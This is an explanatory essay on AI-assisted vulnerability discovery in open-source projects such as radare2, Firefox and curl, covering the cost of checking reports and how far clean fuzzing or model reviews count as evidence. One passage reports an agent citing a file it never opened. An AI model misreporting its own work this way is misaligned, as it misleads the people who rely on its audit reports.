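On 8 October, Anthropic offered open-source projects a free scanning service that bypasses the queue by sending reports straight to maintainers (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). The projects then do the checking that paid security firms would otherwise do. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service only to projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious bugs.

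radare2, a toolkit for analysing compiled programs, was one of the first projects to join. It has more than a million lines of code, and its author maintains it largely alone, as a hobby. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) describes receiving 372 reports in a single email. They came with explanations, inputs that reproduced the bugs, and AddressSanitizer logs. He could test every report and spotted no false alarms. He had already used static analysis and fuzzing for years, and had fixed the bugs that an OpenAI tool found earlier in 2026.

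His employer gave him two weeks to work on the reports. Using coding agents, he fixed about 200 in four days, or roughly one every ten minutes if he worked eight hours a day. That pace would hardly be possible if he had to work out from a description how to trigger each bug.

Anthropic had also supplied patches, but pancake often had to rework them. Some fixed the symptom but not the cause, some ignored design decisions, and some left similar bugs in nearby code. He used agents to search for similar bugs, and the 372 reports grew to roughly 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that would need a broader redesign. For each vulnerability, he also has to assess the impact, identify the change that introduced it and write an advisory.

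### Firefox and its fuzzers

Mozilla had far more people for the same kind of work. According to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, over 100 people contributed code to the effort. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 security bugs that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low.

Mozilla had earlier had models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read high-risk code without running it. These trials showed some promise but produced too many false alarms for large-scale use. The new system uses agentic review, so it can test suspected bugs and discard those that don't reproduce.

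Mozilla built this system on top of its existing fuzzing infrastructure, so part of the set-up already existed. The system still needed a lot of adjustment. Engineers had to connect it to their procedures for removing duplicates, tracking bugs and shipping fixes, and Mozilla says this integration work is specific to each project.

The agents found several bugs in areas where fuzzing had been weak. Fuzzers had missed one of them for years. Like the FFmpeg bug, it involves a 16-bit field, and triggering it requires a table with more than 65,535 rows and a setting that gets around the usual limit. With others, an attacker who already controls the restricted process that displays a web page could break out of it. Mozilla calls such bugs "notoriously difficult" to find with fuzzing, and says AI analysis covers this part of the browser much more completely.

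Mozilla still runs its fuzzers. It fixed 423 security bugs in April: 271 that Mythos Preview found in Firefox 150, 41 from outside reports, and 111 that Mozilla's staff found. About a third of those 111, or roughly 37, came from other techniques such as fuzzing. Mythos Preview found far more, but it was searching the code for the first time, while Mozilla had been fixing bugs found by fuzzers for years.

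Mozilla also saves checking time by rating severity from the symptoms. If AddressSanitizer reports a use-after-free that an ordinary web page could trigger, Mozilla treats the bug as serious and fixes it without first working out whether an attack is practical. This suits a project able to fix hundreds of bugs, but a high rating, which 180 bugs received, does not mean that anyone has demonstrated an attack.

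### Five findings in curl, then 45

The reports were less useful to curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet. Its developers had fuzzed it for years, and other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a Mythos report that the project received in May. The report covered about 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities.

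Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, and his security team spent several hours reviewing the five findings and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation describes. In the report, "confirmed" meant only that a model had reread the source. Its note on method describes agents reading files and checking each finding by "direct source inspection", and doesn't mention running curl.

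Running the program might not have ruled out those three false alarms, because a test would have shown curl behaving as the report described. A reviewer had to know that the developers intended this behavior. The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with barely any false alarms.

A second batch arrived on 5 November from Anthropic's scanning service, and this one included reproducing inputs. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts on the 45 claimed vulnerabilities:

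| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---:|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Real bug but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described bugs that exist, but only five (11%) described vulnerabilities. The standard for confirmation on Anthropic's dashboard is closer to whether the bug exists than to whether it is a vulnerability. The confirmation rate includes bugs that maintainers won't fix, for example because they fall outside the project's threat model, and the outside firms, not the maintainers, decide what counts. Many of curl's 36 ordinary bugs might therefore have passed the firms' review as vulnerabilities.

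This may also explain much of the contrast with radare2. pancake mainly checked whether the reported bugs were real, while curl's developers also considered whether an attacker could plausibly use them. They had recently become stricter about this, which lowers the 11% somewhat. Sanitizers can't determine whether a bug is exploitable in practice, and many of curl's vulnerabilities aren't memory errors. Stenberg, in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, estimates that a memory-safe language would have prevented only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl had confirmed in 2026.

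### What each confirmed vulnerability costs to check

If a check takes $t$ hours of work on average and a share $p$ of the reports are vulnerabilities, checking costs

$$\frac{t}{p}$$

hours per confirmed vulnerability. Suppose each of curl's 45 reports took two hours. The team would have spent 90 hours, or 18 for each of the five vulnerabilities. At the dashboard's rate of 94%, the figure would be just over two hours. Not all of curl's effort was wasted, because most of the reports led to a bug worth fixing.

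Two hours may be too low, since Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, writes that assessing a report takes from hours to several days and usually involves several members of a seven-person team. Curl was then receiving three or four reports a week, so 45 at once would have been about three months' worth. The project stopped accepting vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026, which Stenberg (2026) presented as a chance for the maintainers to rest.

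Curl's experience with AISLE was much better. Over about a year, AISLE's engineers used their own AI tools on curl, which led to 35 published vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, credits accurate findings "backed up by a team of skilled humans". AISLE's staff also wrote several dozen changes to curl's code. AISLE therefore paid people to do some of the work that the scanning service had left to curl's volunteers.

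### Crash, explanation or both

The effort needed to check a report depends partly on what it contains. A developer can use a fuzzer's crashing input to confirm the failure in minutes, but then has to find the cause, which may be far from the crash. Duplicate reports add to the work, as they did in V8.

Single-pass review gives the developer an explanation but no input to run. To reject a wrong report, someone may have to follow the code through several files to show that the supposed failure can't happen. Mozilla points out that such reports take little effort to produce but a lot of time and effort to answer.

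Agentic review can supply both an input that triggers the bug and an explanation of it, as it did for radare2. The input proves only that the program misbehaves, so curl's developers still had to judge whether the behaviour mattered. Stenberg complains that the explanations are always too long, however simple the bug. pancake also dislikes reading them and has a fast model shorten them. A few of the suggested patches for curl were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to write the fix. On 18 November, 11 of the 41 real bugs were still open.

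### Where the money and time go

Public figures are best for the search itself and poor for everything after it.

| Cost | Fuzzing | Single-pass review | Agentic review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine time or tokens | About $12 per bug in the small Jazzer run | $3.35 per run in noperator's ksmbd test | $16 per new vulnerability for Revelio |
| Set-up | Many hours per harness, according to CERT Polska | No figure from Heelan or noperator | No hours or price from Mozilla |
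| Checking | Report counts for V8, but no hours | No hours per report from Heelan or Mozilla | Report counts from Anthropic and curl, but no hours or fees |
| Fixing | No separate figure from Google or Mozilla | No figure from Heelan or noperator | About 200 bugs in four days for radare2; over 100 contributors at Mozilla |

The three methods in the first row can't be compared directly, because the programs and bugs were different. Search costs also depend on which findings count, as in Anthropic's OpenBSD search. Help Net Security puts the price of finding a vulnerability "worth acting on" at a few thousand dollars.

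Anthropic also reports that a serious bug found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to fix on average. This is calendar time, including any time the report spends waiting, so it can't be converted into labour.

By a rough calculation, labour can soon cost more than a cheap search. If a developer's time costs $100 an hour, pancake's ten minutes per fix cost about $17, slightly more than Revelio spent finding each vulnerability. A two-hour check costs $200, so at curl's 11% confirmation rate, checking would cost about $1,800 for each confirmed vulnerability.

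Most of the funding so far pays for model use. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software, and mentions $4 million in earlier donations to open-source security organisations. Credits can pay for a model to write patches but not for the time maintainers spend checking them.

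## What a clean result tells an assessor

When a search finds no vulnerabilities, maintainers have no bug report to check, so an auditor or a company about to buy the software can judge the result only by how the testers searched.

In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) describes meeting a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much risk could remain. The company told him that its researchers relied mostly on experience to decide when to stop fuzzing.

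### Coverage as evidence

Coverage is most useful for showing what a fuzzing campaign did not test. A campaign can't find a bug that needs a particular line to run if no input executes that line, and it can still miss the bug if one does.

Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) reports 26 new vulnerabilities in OSS-Fuzz projects that already had hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. A language model wrote new harnesses for the projects, ran them briefly and corrected its mistakes. An ordinary fuzzer then searched for bugs, so this was fuzzing with a model's help, not code review.

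One of them, CVE-2024-9143, was in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet depends on. The bug had probably been there for two decades, and Google believes that the existing human-written harnesses could not have found it. The earlier fuzzing of OpenSSL, however long it ran, was therefore no evidence that this bug was absent. In another project, a clean result had covered only 77 lines of code before the new harnesses raised the number of executed lines to 5,434.

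Another new bug was in cJSON, in a function that already had a harness, and the model's harness for the same function exposed it. Google explains that line coverage doesn't capture every path and state, and that different flags and configurations can trigger different behaviour. For example, a harness might execute every line of a parser but never combine a particular option with a very long input. Even full branch coverage can miss a bug like the one in CGIF.

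### The chance that the next input does something new

The number of inputs that found nothing new is also evidence. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a method that biologists use to count species in a forest. It treats each input as a captured animal and the input's path through the program as the animal's species. If many paths have each been taken by only one input, the program probably has others that no input has taken.

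Suppose a fuzzer has tried $n$ inputs, and $f_1$ is the number of paths that exactly one input followed. The estimated chance that the next input follows a new path is

$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

The reason is that an input picked at random from the $n$, had it come last, would have been a discovery only if no other input followed the same path. This is true of $f_1$ of the $n$ inputs. Statisticians call the estimate $f_1/n$ the Good-Turing estimator.

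Böhme tried it on a week-long AFL campaign against libjpeg-turbo, an image library, with AddressSanitizer turned on. The campaign found no crashes.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths followed by exactly one input | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input is new | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.6 minutes | 15 minutes |

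An input that exposes a new crash also counts as doing something new, so the chance of finding a crash is no higher than the chance of finding anything new. This gives an upper limit on the remaining risk even when the fuzzer has found no bugs.

But the limit applies to a single input, and AFL was trying about 1,400 inputs a second. If it kept finding new paths at the rate it had reached after 24 hours, it would find more than 90 in another day, and any of them might lead to a crash.

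Böhme also estimates the number of paths the fuzzer has yet to find as $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where $f_2$ is the number of paths that exactly two inputs followed. After 24 hours $f_2$ was 42, which gives 95² / 84, or about 107 undiscovered paths. AFL had found about 5,100 by then, so the campaign looked 98% complete. But by the end of the week it had found 5,392, roughly 300 more, so the estimate was too low by a factor of almost three.

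One likely reason is that the method assumes every input comes from the same distribution, but AFL builds on its discoveries, so after reaching a new part of the program it is more likely to find further paths there. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the standard estimators substantially understate the risk for greybox fuzzers such as AFL. A tester who relies on them may need a campaign orders of magnitude longer than estimated to reach the intended level of risk.

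The estimate can also be far too high if the tester counts blocks of code instead of whole paths, because one input can reach many new blocks at once. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), the 100th input is the first to enter a large part of a program. The number of blocks that only one input has reached jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the formula gives 1,021 / 100 = 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one such block. There are three, so the estimate is 3 / 100 = 0.03. In tests on eight programs, their method wasted about a seventh as much time before stopping.

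A reader can't tell whether a quoted risk estimate is too high or too low without knowing what the tester counted. The estimate also applies only to inputs the fuzzer can generate from its seeds and errors its oracle can recognize. A campaign on libslirp could have reached a very low estimate without reporting the leak.

Attackers also choose their inputs deliberately. A random sequence number had about one chance in two billion of triggering the OpenBSD crash, but someone who understood the code could pick the right one immediately.

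### What more machines would add

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured how the number of bugs found grows with the amount of fuzzing. They ran AFL and libFuzzer, another coverage-guided fuzzer, on almost 300 open-source programs and collected more than four CPU-years of data. Finding the same bugs in half the time takes twice as many machines. With 512 machines instead of one, the time needed to find bugs in 166 campaigns would fall from almost six hours to less than a minute.

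Finding each new bug takes many more inputs because some bugs are far harder to trigger than others. If one input in a million triggers the easiest bug in a program, one in ten million the next, and one in a hundred million the one after that, each additional bug takes about ten times as many inputs as the one before.

Böhme and Falk imagine that Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines. It switches to 100 times as many, finds five new critical bugs in a month, and fixes them. If the number of bugs grows with the logarithm of the number of machines, an attacker with $k$ times Google's new total can expect to find

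$$5 \times \frac{\log k}{\log 100}$$

more in a month. For $k = 2$ this is 0.75 bugs, and finding another five would take 250 million machines. Böhme and Falk put the first attacker's chance of finding a bug at about 15% or less, but by this formula 15% is the chance for each of the five bugs separately.

The law assumes that machines can share discoveries instantly and without overhead, because Böhme and Falk rescaled the times from their existing runs instead of running larger groups of machines. In practice, finding the extra bugs would take even more computing power. Progress can also speed up again after a slow period, as it did on the XML library libxml2.

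The law applies to one fuzzer with one set-up. A new harness exposed the OpenSSL bug, and an attacker who reads the source may not need a fuzzer. Once a campaign has slowed, an assessor will usually learn more from a different harness or method than from more machines.

Testers can choose a stopping point in advance. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues) gives the example of stopping when a fuzzer covers fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes. *Raise or Check?* (2026) predicts which projects need additional fuzzing sessions. In its simulation, even the most efficient strategy needed about 92 extra sessions per vulnerability found, so one more clean session is weak evidence that no vulnerabilities remain.

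### Repeated clean reviews by a model

Model reviews have no established stopping rule of this kind. The formula for repeated runs applies only if the runs are independent and the chance of finding the bug is known, but runs of the same model often miss the same bugs.

In Tal and colleagues' test of small JavaScript applications, two Claude Opus 4.6 configurations missed every cross-site request forgery flaw on the reference list in all five runs. Such a flaw lets another website submit requests in a logged-in user's name. The other three configurations, which used Opus 4.7 or Sonnet 4.6, found it in every run. Five clean reviews by Opus 4.6 would therefore have been no better evidence than one that this flaw was absent. Semgrep found a similar split between models when it gave them only the faulty OpenBSD function. Gemini missed the bug in all eight runs, while DeepSeek identified at least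 one of its conditions in all eight.

Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, argues that a single model tends to look at code in the same way each time, and gives this as a reason to treat models as interchangeable parts of its scanning system.

*Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends stopping after two consecutive clean passes, although its own audit, of written instructions for a group of AI agents, stopped after one to save time and money. The rule would work badly for Heelan's experiment. o3 found the Kerberos bug in only 8% of runs, so two consecutive runs would both miss it 85% of the time.

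Even a review that finds bugs doesn't show that the rest of the file is clean. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), the open model Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the vulnerabilities in C files that contained one, but only 39% in files that contained nine. The model is old, but its results show why a team should repeat the review after fixing the reported bugs.

A clean review also leaves few clues about where it might be wrong, because the model usually doesn't record why it judged each function safe. The reader can't tell whether the model misunderstood a function or never looked at it. Systems such as Code-Augur are an exception because they write the model's assumptions into the program as checks.

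Li and colleagues examined the C and C++ vulnerabilities that their two agents, Codex and Claude Code, missed. In 40 of Codex's 44 misses and 40 of Claude Code's 45, the agent had overlooked a relevant function or its role, or had not explored the necessary path. A list of the files each agent opened would expose some of these gaps. The list should come from the tool's logs rather than the agent's own account, because *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) reports that in one of 26 runs an agent cited a file it had never opened.

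Clean results also go out of date as models improve. Aggarwal and Singh's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* describes a two-week search of Firefox with Opus 4.6 in early 2026 that led to 22 confirmed vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview then found the 271 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. The second search used a better model and may also have been larger, but it shows that the first missed many bugs.

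### Estimating what remains

Prossimo, the Internet Security Research Group's memory-safety project, expects Firefox to have far fewer security bugs by the end of 2026 but says nobody knows how many it has. Some researchers have tried to estimate such numbers with the method biologists use to count fish. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) cites VSAT, a system that applies this method to language-model audits of web applications.

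The method is unreliable when the searches share blind spots. In Tal and colleagues' test, one Opus 4.6 configuration matched the same 25 of the 44 findings on the reference list in all five runs. Any two of those runs give an estimated total of 25 × 25 / 25 = 25, which leaves out the 19 findings that every run missed.

Aggarwal and Singh, who work for the security company HackerOne, suggest another method, which compares two equally thorough searches in a row. Suppose the first team finds 80 vulnerabilities and the developers fix them, after which the second team finds 60. The second team found a quarter less, so the first must have removed a quarter of the total, which was therefore 320. In general, if the searches find $n_1$ and $n_2$ vulnerabilities, the original total is

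$$N = \frac{n_1^2}{n_1 - n_2}.$$

These numbers are hypothetical, and the formula also assumes that every bug is equally easy to find. If the second search finds nothing, the formula gives $N = n_1$, meaning no bugs are left, even if both teams missed the same bugs. If both searches find nothing, it gives 0/0. The fish method has the same problem, so neither can estimate the risk after an entirely clean assessment. Böhme's method can because it counts paths, which a fuzzer records even when it finds no bugs.

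### Using recall on known bugs

An assessor can instead measure how often a model finds known bugs of the same kind. Suppose there is an even chance that a module contains one vulnerability, and the model would find it with probability $r$. After a clean review, the chance that the vulnerability is there is

$$\frac{1-r}{2-r}.$$

A clean review by Claude Code would be fairly good evidence that code has no memory leaks, but poor evidence that it has no use-after-free bugs. In Li and colleagues' study, Claude Code found 80% of memory leaks and 36% of use-after-free bugs. At those rates, if each kind of bug had a 50% chance of being present before the review, a clean result would lower that chance to 17% for memory leaks and 39% for use-after-free bugs.

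This assumes that the model does equally well on the new code. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) comes closer to meeting that assumption by testing agents on one organisation's own past vulnerabilities. The test set includes 40 code changes that introduced a vulnerability. If an agent caught 24 of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 74%. The known vulnerabilities came from outside researchers, paid security tests and the organisation's engineers, so the test can't measure how well an agent finds kinds of bug that they all missed.

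### The OpenSSF guide

On 20 October 2026, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released a guide to finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI. OpenSSF (2026) advises developers to start with a short prompt and a reasonably good model instead of waiting for the best one, and then to keep running AI until repeated runs, "using multiple approaches", stop finding anything useful.

Tal and colleagues' results suggest that variety matters at least as much as repetition. OpenSSF's announcement of the guide doesn't specify a number of runs, so developers still have to decide from experience when to stop, as the medical-device testers did.

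The guide also recommends finding possible vulnerabilities in one step and confirming them in another. An agent that does both at once often dismisses real ones. DeepSeek made this kind of mistake with the OpenBSD bug in Semgrep's test. An assessment that reports only the final verdict would omit the discarded finding.

OpenSSF recommends turning every fixed vulnerability, including those found by review, into a regression test, a static analysis rule or a fuzzing harness, so that the bug can't return unnoticed.

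A clean retest after a fix needs the same caution. In the guide's chapter *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler cites a review in which 86% of model-written patches blocked the exploit supplied with the bug, but he warns that blocking that exploit is not a full repair. Under stricter checks on a different set of bugs, models correctly repaired only about half. The gpsd developers' first fix was also incomplete.

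### What an assessment should state

An assessment also has to state what it counts as a vulnerability. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) gives the example of software that only an administrator can use. If the software lets its user do something that requires administrator rights, that is not a vulnerability. The table lists this and the other details a reader needs to interpret a clean result.

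| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Date, version and build options | OSS-Fuzz's harness compiled SQLite without the faulty extension. |
| Threat model | curl's team classed 36 of 45 claimed vulnerabilities as ordinary bugs. |
| Code covered, according to coverage data or tool logs | Two fuzzers covered only about 19% of GStreamer. |
| Oracle | AddressSanitizer could not detect the libslirp leak. |
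| Harnesses, seeds, number of inputs and current rate of new coverage | After a day on libjpeg-turbo, AFL was still finding a new path about every 15 minutes. |
| Models, instructions and number of runs, including empty ones | o3 missed the Kerberos bug in most runs, even though Heelan had named the type of bug. |
| Whether the model or another tool ran the code | In curl's first Mythos report, "confirmed" meant that a model had reread the source. |
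| How the testers confirmed or dismissed findings | OpenSSF warns that agents may dismiss real vulnerabilities. |
| Recall on known bugs, by type | Claude Code found memory leaks far more reliably than use-after-free bugs. |

For example, a buyer can conclude almost nothing from the sentence "An AI-assisted review found no vulnerabilities." A more useful report on an imaginary document viewer might read:

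> On 1 December we built version 4.2 with default options and AddressSanitizer. We counted any memory error that a malicious document could cause. One harness ran for 24 hours, tried 120 million inputs and executed 70% of the file parser's branches. It caused no crash but was still reaching new code every 15 minutes. Two models, which could run the program, each reviewed the parser five times for memory errors. According to their logs, they opened 38 of its 40 files. We dismissed all 12 bugs they suspected because none caused a sanitizer error.

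The buyer can conclude that the parser probably has no memory errors that random changes to a document would easily trigger. The report also shows what to examine next: the two unopened files, the 30% of branches that the fuzzer never reached, and the 12 suspicions, some of which may be logic bugs that AddressSanitizer can't confirm. If the buyer plans to turn on optional features, someone will have to test that build separately.
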